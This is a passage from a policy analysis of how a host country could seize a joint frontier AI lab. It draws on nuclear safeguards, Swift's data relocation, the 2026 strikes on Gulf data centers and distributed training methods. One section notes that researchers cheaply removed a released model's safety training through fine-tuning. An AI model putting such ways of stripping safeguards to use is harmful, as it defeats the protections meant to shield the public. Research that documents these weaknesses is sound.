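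Urenco did suffer a very damaging theft, though it lost none of its own machines or drawings. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor that was helping develop the centrifuges. He copied designs and lists of suppliers, and at the end of 1975 he went home to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Spreading the plants over three countries did nothing to prevent the theft, and may have made it easier by involving more firms and staff.

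But even with the designs, Pakistan needed years to build thousands of centrifuges and make them work. The company has since made copying harder at its American plant, where it supplies the centrifuges as "black boxes", without giving the United States the technology for making them.

In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts whether more of the world's enrichment plants should be under multinational control. Their report (INFCIRC/640, February 2005) considered five approaches, ranging from better commercial supply contracts, through guarantees and fuel banks backed by the IAEA, to converting national plants into joint ones and building new joint plants. The experts recognised that a host might expel the foreign staff, leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and run a joint plant for itself.

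Nuclear planners hoped that a multinational workforce would make it harder for the host country to seize a plant, since partners would be watching from inside. But they also worried that a joint plant could spread sensitive knowledge to countries that didn't yet have it. A joint AI lab would face the same dilemma. Foreign engineers could warn their governments if the host began to interfere, but each of them could also copy sensitive information.

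Governments found it easiest to agree on a fuel bank. The IAEA opened one in October 2019 at a metals plant in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel one large power reactor, for countries whose normal supplier has cut them off for political reasons. Under a 2015 host agreement, the uranium belongs to the agency, while Kazakhstan guards the site and grants the agency legal immunities. The agency also needed transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked.

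The bank comes close to what Bowie had in mind. The site is remote from most countries that might want the fuel, and the uranium would need much more processing before it could be used in a bomb. Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant to do this, and as the world's largest uranium producer it has little use for the fuel. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s. The host agreement has therefore never been tested against a government that badly wanted the uranium.

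### American weapons on allied soil

Finished nuclear weapons need no processing, and from the 1950s the United States kept thousands of them in allied countries. American law required American custody, but the weapons were meant for allied aircraft and missiles as well as American ones. The host often owned the plane, employed the pilot and controlled the land around the base.

The first safeguard required two people. Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963. A British officer had a key to start the launch, and an American officer had another to arm the warhead. This gave both governments a veto as long as both officers were free to refuse. But the two keys were in the same place, and a host with enough soldiers could have taken the American one.

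Other arrangements were even looser. Members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in late 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. Agnew later recalled seeing German planes that carried American nuclear bombs, guarded by one young American soldier. The legislators worried about accidents and officers who might act on their own, but also about the host countries. Turkey's army had overthrown its government that May, and American missiles were due to arrive there.

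Agnew and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, argued for a coded lock inside the weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The weapon's arming circuit would not work without the right code, and the codes stayed under American control. Early locks used codes of only a few digits. Later ones used longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

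The coded lock improved on the two keys because the United States could keep the code far from the host's soldiers. A state with good engineers and enough time might still bypass an early lock, or take the weapon apart and use the plutonium in its own. But the lock gave the United States time to negotiate or to recover the weapon, and probably made seizure less attractive.

American officials have not treated the locks as sufficient. When Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, the United States took its nuclear bombs off both countries' planes and put them into storage. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to the air base at Incirlik, where the United States kept an estimated 50 bombs. The base ran on generators for about a week. The authorities also arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of involvement in the coup.

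There is no sign that anyone tried to take the bombs, so the locks were not tested. A power cut also would not disable a bomb in an underground vault, but it would force a data center of 100,000 chips to stop most of its work within minutes or hours.

### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was host to about 1,900 strategic warheads, for long-range missiles and bombers, and a few thousand smaller nuclear weapons. Russia had removed the smaller ones by May 1992. Ukraine took over the bases and asked the troops there to swear loyalty to it, but Moscow still had the launch codes.

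Ukraine was much better equipped than most hosts to get around this. It had nuclear physicists and guidance engineers, and had built some of the missiles in its own factories. Estimates of how long it would need to gain control of the weapons ranged from several months to about a year and a half. Keeping them working would have taken longer and cost more, because Russia made and serviced the warheads and Ukraine had no plant for replacing worn-out parts.

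In January 1994 the Ukrainian government agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, money and debt relief. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left in June 1996.

The codes helped Moscow, since Ukraine could not threaten to launch the missiles during the two years of negotiation. But Ukraine also needed Western aid and diplomatic recognition, and keeping the warheads would have put both at risk, so we can't tell how much of the outcome was due to the locks. Physical possession was still valuable, because Ukraine got a good deal in return for weapons it couldn't fire. A joint lab's host might likewise expect to be paid for giving back an encrypted model and a building full of chips.

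Russia broke its side of the bargain with Ukraine when it took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Other governments have noticed, so a host that had seized a lab might now be more reluctant to give it up in exchange for a promise. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with the host as the party worried that the promise will be broken.

### How long a host would have to wait

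The nuclear planners accepted that a host could take the plants, the material or even the weapons. They counted on a delay before the host could use them. The table compares these delays with those for an AI model. The first three entries come from the consultants and scientists of 1946, and the AI entries are rough judgements.

| What the host holds | What it still has to do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
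| International plants and stockpiles under the 1946 plan | Make weapons in quantity | A year or more |
| Denatured material, with no separation plant | Build a plant and process the material | One to three years |
| Denatured material, with a plant ready | Process the material | Some months |
| Soviet strategic weapons in Ukraine | Bypass or replace the codes | Several months to a year and a half |
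| Readable weights, with suitable chips | Load the file and start it | Hours or days |
| Encrypted weights, with the keys abroad | Get the keys, or read the model while it runs | Unknown |

The delay for readable weights is short because the file is the finished product. The consultants of 1946 were fairly relaxed about sharing scientific knowledge. They thought it might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all, because the rival would still have to spend many years building plants. They expected America's advantage to rest on "material things". A model's weights can be moved as easily as theoretical knowledge, but most of the expensive work has already gone into them.

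The host would still need chips, though not many to run a single copy. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, and running it would take a few more. A small country without a frontier data center could probably get that many. Running thousands of copies at once, or training a successor, would take far more, so a host with little compute of its own would face a real delay.

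Keeping stockpiles small doesn't work for model weights either. A host that seized a tenth of the Authority's plutonium could make a tenth as many bombs, but a host that seized one copy of the weights could make as many more copies as it liked. The members could store the weights in fewer places, which would make theft harder, but a successful thief would still get the whole model.

The closest equivalent to denaturing is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this is much easier to reverse than anything the scientists of 1946 considered. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from a large model that Meta had released, for less than $200. O'Brien and colleagues had more success in 2025 when they left texts on biological threats out of the training data. Their small models resisted substantial further training on the missing subject, but a host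 that had seized the lab's chips and data could train for longer. Many capabilities also have no separate harmful part to remove. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help its owner repair them or attack someone else's computers.

The members would also have warning if a host seized a plant, and inspectors can measure nuclear material to check whether any is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would show no loss. The lab's records might show a large data transfer, unless the host had tampered with them. The members might learn of the copy only from the host's use of it, and by then they would have lost the year that the consultants expected them to have to respond.

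The idea of a balance applies better to AI, and in one respect it would be cheaper than in 1946, because the lab could give every member the weights instead of building a second plant. A host that seized its copy would then have no model that the others lacked. But the members would also lose joint control over how each used the model, and there would be more places to steal it from. They would still have very unequal numbers of chips, which is a reason to consider dispersing the compute as well. The balance of 1946 also depended on a country being able to start a few weeks late without being badly hurt. A few weeks might matter a great deal if a host could use its chips to improve the model faster than anyone else.

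Locks are the one nuclear remedy that might be more useful for AI than for bombs. Plutonium stays usable for decades, so a host that needed a year to get past a lock would still have a bomb. AI models have been going out of date within about a year, so a lock that held that long would leave the host with an old model, provided the other members had been able to keep training elsewhere.

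## Would a neutral site be safer?

Bowie wanted to keep nuclear material far from any state likely to want it. For AI, the equivalent would be to put the joint lab in a country that has little use for the lab. A neutral site is either in a state that isn't aligned with any of the main rivals in the project or outside every state. The evidence comes from proposals, a banking network that moved some of its data to Switzerland, and attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026.

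### The case for a neutral host

Switzerland has no military rival it hopes to overtake, so sole control of a model that can break into defence networks would be worth much less to it than to the United States or China. It would also lose more by breaking its word. Many foreign companies choose Switzerland or Singapore because they expect the government to keep its promises, and a government that seized a lab would frighten banks and manufacturers as well as AI firms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, described his country's stability and trustworthiness as "intangible assets that others would die to have", as Ang reported in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (2026).

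Both differences affect the condition for seizure, p × S − C > J. In the earlier illustration, a small host with a share worth 2 gained by seizing the lab if its chance of making the assets work was above 0.22. If the host valued the prize at only 30 instead of 100, that chance would have to be above 0.73. If departing investors then raised the penalty from 20 to 30, seizure would never pay. A host's lack of interest in the prize could therefore protect the lab even when the host's stake is small.

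The argument assumes that a host would seize the lab to use it, but a host might prefer to be paid for leaving it alone. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compare large hosts of compute to OPEC's oil exporters. They think that even a single-digit share of the world's supply would give a country influence if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. A neutral host could make that threat even if it had no use for the models, though doing so would damage its reputation.

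### Proposals and passing mentions

Geneva is the usual precedent for a neutral site. CERN's founders considered Danish, Dutch, Swiss and French sites and quickly chose Geneva, according to a history by Seifert. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* attributes the choice to Swiss neutrality and accessibility. The phrase "CERN for AI" also comes from Geneva, where the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed the idea at a UN summit in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in the city.

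The projects that have since borrowed the name don't involve a frontier lab in a neutral country. Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) pools computing time, data and researchers from several countries for work on climate, farming, health and humanitarian aid. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes ICAIN as decentralised, so it has no single site to seize.

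The European Union's version of a CERN for AI is for its own members. When Swissinfo asked in 2025 whether Switzerland might take part, a Commission spokeswoman replied that the reference to CERN was symbolic. The Swiss communications ministry was "generally open" to collaboration but had held no concrete talks about hosting. CFG, a Brussels think tank that has campaigned for a CERN for AI, would start with EU and associated countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which would make Switzerland one member among many.

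Singapore has a slightly better claim, because Hausenloy and colleagues named it as an example of neutral ground for MAGIC, though they did not work out what hosting would involve. So far, Singapore has company offices. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Tencent have expanded there, and OpenAI has committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million), partly for a lab that helps customers use its models.

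The Gulf states have offered land, energy and money for commercial data centers, and Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies might let a foreign state apply its own rules inside one. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have attracted developers with low-tax energy and fast permits. All four belong to NATO, so they would be neutral only in a dispute between allies. MacAskill's proposed treaty for Forethought would put half the compute in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, so it doesn't use a neutral site.

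### How Swift moved its data to Switzerland

Swift, a bank-owned cooperative, carries payment instructions between banks. It is based in Belgium, but in the early 2000s it stored every message for 124 days at two data centers, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed. *The International Dimension of the SWIFT Affair* (Köppel, 2011) describes the consequences of keeping a copy in the United States.

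After the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa, the CIA and the US Treasury asked Swift for access to its network. Swift refused, partly because it could not search the messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury sent Swift's center in Virginia administrative subpoenas, which did not need a judge's approval. It issued them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also lets a president freeze foreign property. Swift complied. The first subpoenas covered every message from a given period, and later ones were narrower.

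Swift's managers had expected the arrangement to be temporary, and in late 2003 they discussed pulling out. The American government invited them to Washington to meet the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the director of the FBI, and they agreed to continue in return for further safeguards. From April 2004, two Swift officials could be present while the CIA searched the data, but they couldn't see the search software or the results. Members of a joint lab who plan to rely on inspectors should ask what the inspectors will be able to see.

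The public learned of the programme from American newspapers in June 2006. It had also covered payments into and out of neutral Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *CIA has access to Swiss transactions*. This case is closer to secret copying than any of the six disputes over seized assets, because the United States took only copies, the network ran normally, and Swift told a group of central banks but not its customers.

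That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that Swift had broken Belgian and European law, but reversed the finding in 2008. Swift complained that it was caught between Belgian privacy law and American counter-terrorism law. In February 2007, members of the European Parliament called on Swift to stop copying European data to Virginia or to move its second site out of American jurisdiction, according to DatacenterDynamics. Swift decided to build a third center, in Switzerland, as part of a €150 million program. Since early 2010, messages between European banks have stayed in Europe, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. Countries elsewhere could choose where to keep their messages, and Köppel reports that most preferred Europe.

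The move meant the Treasury could no longer get those messages by serving an order in Virginia, so it asked European governments for them. In September 2009, before the Swiss center had opened, Swift's chief executive told the European Parliament that the new arrangement had been "the catalyst" for talks between the EU and the United States (Swift 2009). The Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July. From August, Swift's center in the EU had to hand over data in response to valid requests. The programme produced more than 58,000 leads between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*.

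Europeans did gain from the move. Their governments had a say in the terms, Europol now checks each request, and ordinary euro transfers are exempt. But Swiss neutrality contributed very little, because the messages were also stored in the Netherlands, where EU law applied. A joint lab that trained its models in Switzerland and kept a backup of the weights in a member state would have the same weakness.

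The location of the data centers also didn't protect Swift from pressure on the company itself. In November 2018 it cut off several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, even though Swift is a Belgian company and the EU opposed those sanctions.

### Pressure on a small host

Swift's experience suggests that a stronger state may get what it wants by leaning on the host. If the host hands over the lab, it loses its share, J, and pays the other members' penalty, C. If it refuses, the stronger state does it some amount of harm, R. The host gives in when

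R > J + C

With J at 2 and C at 30, as in the example above, any threat worse than 32 would be enough. Small trading countries have a high C because they depend on foreign business, but for the same reason a large state can easily make R high. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and it lowered the rate to 15% that November only as part of a deal in which Swiss companies promised large investments in America. That dispute was about trade, and a government that wanted a frontier model might do much more.

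A foreign government can also reach a company through its founders and staff. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale. Ang explains that Manus's remaining operations in China were enough for Beijing to claim authority. Singapore couldn't protect the deal, though it had done nothing wrong as a host. A joint lab would employ people from many countries. It might also hire an American company to run its data center, which would give Washington the kind of authority that Richardson and colleagues describe.

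Neutrality is also getting harder to maintain. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes two rival groupings. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Singapore has joined Pax Silica. American officials have since drafted a letter warning partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", though they may not send it. Malaysia has stayed out and wants to buy chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, which makes it a more neutral host than Singapore.

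A host may also be less neutral than it seems. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold deliberately weakened cipher machines to governments around the world. Buyers trusted the machines partly because they were Swiss. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993.

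### Attacks on Gulf data centers

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). On 1 March, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size (cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

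Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails. The strikes disabled two of them. More than 109 services failed or slowed, according to Free Press Journal, and Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Fire suppression systems added water damage. Later strikes hit Amazon's sites again, and the company expected repairs to take months, according to *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* in Tom's Hardware.

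The danger in this case came from a third state that objected to the data centers' owner. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited the sites' role in supporting American forces. The UAE and Bahrain both host American troops, so neither was neutral. Iran would also have found it much harder to hit Zurich. But an enemy of the United States might regard a lab with American members as an American asset wherever it was. Swiss police have had to guard Swift's center in Diessenhofen against sabotage since some Russian banks lost access to the network in 2022, according to IamExpat's *SWIFT HQ in Switzerland to be given police protection to avoid sabotage*.

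The August 2026 Brookings paper on frontier data centers abroad opens with the March strikes and lists four risks. Spies or insiders could steal the weights or sabotage the site. The host's laws might compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The host could gain political leverage, because moving a large data center is slow and expensive. Someone could also attack the building, and no agreement with the host can remove that risk.

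Brookings writes about American interests, but a joint lab's members would face the same risks. A neutral host would probably be less tempted to misuse its laws or leverage. It might be worse at stopping theft, because it admits diplomats from every side and may have too few counterintelligence officers to watch them. It may also have no allies to help defend the site. Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway were neutral when Germany invaded them in 1940.

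### What a slower site would cost

Members would also have to wait for the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years and found that time to power (how soon the chips are running) mattered most. In the United States, a one-year delay reduced the data center's value by $543 million, or about 5.5%, while doubling the price of electricity reduced it by $441 million. Cheap land and labour make little difference because chips and other computing equipment account for most of the cost, and their price is about the same everywhere.

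The UAE was fastest, at about 22 months from approval to first operation, followed by the United States at 24. Britain needed 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The paper says that many of its assumptions are contestable and that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training. It also tests the effect of the war. A short conflict would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States instead of 3.5% ahead, and a long one would put it 7.8% behind, in sixth place. One estimate it cites has the price of war insurance in the Gulf rising nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

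For governments, 5.5% might be a reasonable premium for a host that was much less likely to seize the lab. But the model measures a company's profits. A joint lab that started a year late could be a generation behind its rivals, and its members might lose interest before it opened.

### Four candidates compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. Carnegie's model includes the UAE and Finland but not Switzerland or Singapore.

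| Candidate | Host's own motive to seize | Exposure to outside force | Available power | Dependence on foreign chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Low | Low for invasion, high for trade pressure | Limited | Total; not a formal US ally |
| Singapore | Low | Moderate; relies on sea trade | Very limited; mostly imported gas | Total for AI chips; in Pax Silica |
| UAE | Moderate; wants to be an AI power | High; struck in 2026 | Good, and quick to connect | Total; needs American licences |
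| Finland | Low to moderate | High in a war with Russia, but NATO would help | Good, with cheap cooling | Total; close US ally |

Power is the main difficulty for the two most neutral candidates, Switzerland and Singapore. CFG estimated that a European lab would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on no more than five campuses, to compete in 2026. Each superchip combines two AI chips, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses a little over 200 megawatts for 100,000 AI chips, so the lab would need roughly 800 megawatts. Over a year, that would be about an eighth of the electricity either country uses. Either could host one of the five campuses much more easily than the whole lab.

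Indonesia shows that a country outside both blocs can host a large site. A 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam is due to start running 170,000 Nvidia chips in early 2027, according to Wong and colleagues. But an Australian firm will operate it, and Indonesia had blackouts in mid-2026.

None of the four candidates can make its own frontier AI chips. This dependence would discourage a host from seizing the lab, but it also gives the United States leverage over the lab even if the host never seizes it. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to Switzerland, Singapore and the UAE, while exempting Finland and 17 other close partners. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. A later administration could write a similar rule, and a more neutral host would be more likely to face export caps.

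### Orbit and the sea

The high seas and outer space belong to no state, but anything built there still has a legal host. Under the law of the sea, a ship on the high seas is subject to the state whose flag it flies, and a fixed platform within 200 nautical miles of a coast is generally subject to the coastal state. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. The European Space Agency registers its own satellites, so a joint lab created by treaty might be able to do the same. Existing computing projects at sea and in orbit are tiny compared with what a lab would need. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed cylinder on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, in British waters and with power from the shore. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, and Google announced that month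 that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. A host's soldiers couldn't reach a large data center in orbit, but a government could seize the ground stations it would need to receive instructions and return results.

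## Would splitting the compute among members help?

If no single host is safe enough, a joint lab could split its chips among several, so that a seizure by one would leave the rest running. The same idea, called strategic balance, was proposed for nuclear plants in 1946. How well it works for data centers depends on whether distant sites can train one model together, and on how much compute each host already has outside the lab. No joint frontier lab has tried it, so the evidence comes from proposals, engineering tests and arithmetic.

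### Where the proposals would put the chips

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought puts half of the project's compute on American territory and the other half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". He wants half in the United States because that would make the project more attractive to the US government, without which his plan can't start, and because electricity there generally costs less than in the other likely founding countries and would be easier to expand. The treaty's wording would allow the foreign half to be spread over eight countries or placed entirely in Germany, in which case Japan and Canada would depend on the German government as well as the American one.

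Bostrom suggests placing a significant portion of his proposed AGI company's data centers in several countries, as far as security allows, to make expropriation harder. He gives no percentage. If the United States broke its promises, the other governments could seize the sites on their own soil as a last resort.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, discusses a frontier project led by the United States with its allies, and favours building it in the United States. He considers a "virtual" cluster spread over several data centers, perhaps in several countries, but expects it to be less efficient, more expensive, and harder to secure and monitor. The project would also find it harder to convince rivals that it had no secret training run under way.

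Belfield worries less than MacAskill about American control. He thinks the American government would probably make the final decisions, while allies could object or withdraw. But if all the chips were in the United States, allies that withdrew would leave them behind.

The European plans all involve several sites. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core facilities for their bridge powers, CFG proposes up to five campuses, and the European Future AI Initiative would use the members' public computers.

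### How distant sites train one model

To train a model, software feeds it a batch of data, works out how each weight should change to improve the result, makes the changes, and moves on to the next batch. The simplest way to divide this work is data parallelism. Each site has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. The sites then exchange their proposed changes and all apply the average, so their copies stay identical.

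The proposed changes take up about as much space as the model itself. For a model with a trillion weights, that is two terabytes per batch. An office connection of 10 gigabits per second would need about 27 minutes to send that much data, but a large training run may need an exchange every few seconds.

A dedicated network could keep up with training split across many sites, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, 2025). It describes a hypothetical training run using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion weights and take 100 days to train, using about 100 times as much computation as the largest run at the time. Each batch would take nearly five seconds.

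Sevilla and Troynikov wanted each exchange to take no more than a quarter of a second, so that communication would add at most 5% to the training time. This would require links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second between neighbouring sites. A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. They estimated that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips.

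An international lab would have more trouble linking sites across an ocean. MAREA, a cable between the United States and Spain, carries 200 terabits per second, and a transatlantic link in this network would need 30 times that capacity. Neighbouring countries on one continent could lay fibre along their roads instead. Belfield lists Canada among the allies with cheap industrial power and plenty of generating capacity, so it would be a convenient place for much of MacAskill's foreign half of the compute. But Canada is very exposed to American pressure.

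### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for many batches. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. After H training steps, the sites compare their weights with those they started from and average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ [θₘ(t−H) − θₘ(t)]

Here M is the number of sites, θₘ(t) is the weights at site m after step t, and the sum runs over all sites. A second piece of software, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues from the result. Because the sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, they send roughly 1/H as much.

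Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors could set H as high as 500 with only a small loss in performance. Dividing 6 petabits per second by 500 gives 12 terabits per second, or 6% of MAREA's capacity. No published test has used a model near that size, but this rough calculation suggests that an ocean between sites needn't rule out joint training. Later versions of DiLoCo also compress the updates and send them a piece at a time while training continues.

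But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so merging them works less well than updating one shared model at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the method's main limitation. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. By that estimate, a lab that split 20 units of compute across eight sites would get the results of about 13 units at one site.

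More recent tests are encouraging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared training on eight semi-independent groups of chips with conventional training, and found about the same performance for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. The researchers also changed how the groups' updates are merged, which may explain part of the improvement over earlier tests. Frontier models are far larger, so the performance penalty at that scale is still uncertain.

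Belfield's main evidence on efficiency was an older experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion weights took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. His efficiency objection now looks weaker than it did in 2024, but his objections about security and monitoring don't depend on training speed.

### What happens when a site drops out

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest. In the decoupled version, a central coordinator, the "syncer", collects updates from whichever groups are ready and continues without the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop broken machines.

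If a host disconnected its site, the effect on the syncer would be much like that of a power cut, and the other members could continue training more slowly. But the simulated failures were accidents, and a hostile host might stay connected and send corrupted updates.

The syncer also has its own copy of the shared model, so the members would need to choose its location carefully. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, so it could be located in a country with few AI chips. The members would be wise to keep a spare syncer in another country.

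Data parallelism and DiLoCo both put a complete copy of the model at every site, so a host that seized one small data center would have all the weights, if it could read them. Members could avoid this with model parallelism, which gives each site only part of the model. The company Pluralis Research has trained a model of 8 billion weights this way over the internet, compressing the data that passes between computers by up to 100 times.

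With model parallelism, any host could stop the whole lab by disconnecting its own machines, because the other sites can't continue without the parts of the model stored on them. Keeping spare copies of those parts at other sites would solve this, but it would also bring some hosts closer to having a complete model.

### The largest multi-site runs

| Run | Weights | Sites and connection |
|---|---|---|
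| Nvidia test, May 2025 | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 km apart |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Not public | Several nearby buildings |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Scattered sites on the internet |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Volunteers on ordinary internet links |
| Google's decoupled test, 2026 | 12 billion | Four American regions, 2–5 gigabits per second |

Google's test used links that many data centers could get without building a new network. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the test ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. Google's models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of standard tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

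These four regions were all in one country and belonged to one company. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run closer to that of a lab whose members don't fully trust each other, since anyone could join and the organisers used software to check each participant's contribution. The model was broadly competitive with others of its size trained in one place. But a government that wants a frontier model has much more to gain from cheating than a volunteer does.

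At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs completed over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the biggest frontier models. It considered frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubted that small developers would gather enough chips this decade. Governments could buy the chips more easily and could also pay for better connections.

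Large companies have been connecting their own sites. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. Sevilla and Troynikov still expect companies to prefer a single campus where they can find enough power. Long links add equipment that can fail and need permits along the whole route. A single campus can also run any training method that a distributed network can, but some methods need more communication than the network can provide.

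### Running the finished model

A finished model is much easier to run across several sites. Each site can answer its own users' requests without exchanging data with the others, so it needs a copy of the weights and enough chips but no special network.

Belfield suggests that an allied project could train its models in one place and send them to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that supplies uranium to nuclear power stations. Inspectors would have to check that the recipients didn't copy the weights or train the model further for dangerous uses. Each recipient's government would also have a working model that it could seize.

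Some training can be split almost as easily. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to favour the better attempts. Different sites can produce the attempts, even if their copies of the model are a few updates old.

The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers in this way to train INTELLECT-2. The computers making the attempts supplied four times as much compute as those updating the weights. A joint lab could therefore update the weights at one site and make most of the attempts elsewhere. Sevilla and Troynikov expect a 10-gigawatt cluster to spend much of its compute on this kind of work, so splitting a lab may become easier as training methods change.

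### An even split that leaves no balance

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 75 of them in the United States, which is close to the share Abecassis and colleagues estimate. A joint project owns 20 units and splits them evenly, with 10 in the United States and 10 in other member countries. The United States then seizes the 10 units it hosts.

Each side has 10 units of the project's compute. But another 65 units are on American territory, mostly belonging to companies the American government could order to help. The rest of the world has at most 25, including the project's foreign half. About 15 of those are in China, which might not help the other members.

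| Chips counted | United States | Others | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own | 10 | 10 | None |
| Every chip in the world | 75 | 25 | 3 to 1 |
| Every chip, without China's | 75 | 10 | 7.5 to 1 |
| The project's, plus a third of other American chips | 31.7 | 10 | 3.2 to 1 |

The last row allows for the difficulty of redirecting chips that are busy serving customers. It assumes that China doesn't help and that the other members have no spare chips outside the project. Even then, the United States would have more than three times as much compute.

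MacAskill's treaty would forbid members from training models above a certain size outside the project without permission. This would limit the use of national chips as long as everyone obeyed it, but a government that had just seized the lab would probably ignore this rule too.

Moving the project's American half abroad would leave 65 units in the United States and 35 elsewhere. An even split of 50 each would require moving 25 units out of the United States, which is more than the project owns. The other countries could instead build 50 new units to match the American total of 75, but that addition would be two and a half times the size of the whole project.

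Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year. If both sides kept growing at that rate, a threefold lead would equal about eight months of growth and a 7.5-fold lead about fifteen. The members might be further behind if the United States also stopped selling them chips.

Splitting the compute restrains smaller hosts much more. If five countries shared the foreign half equally, each would host two units of the project's compute. A country that seized its share would face a project with 18 units left, and most of the world's other chips would be in the United States.

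A partnership without the United States could also be better balanced, provided no member had far more national compute than the rest. With five equal sites, a host that seized one would have a fifth of the lab's chips and the other members would have four-fifths.

### Seizing in return

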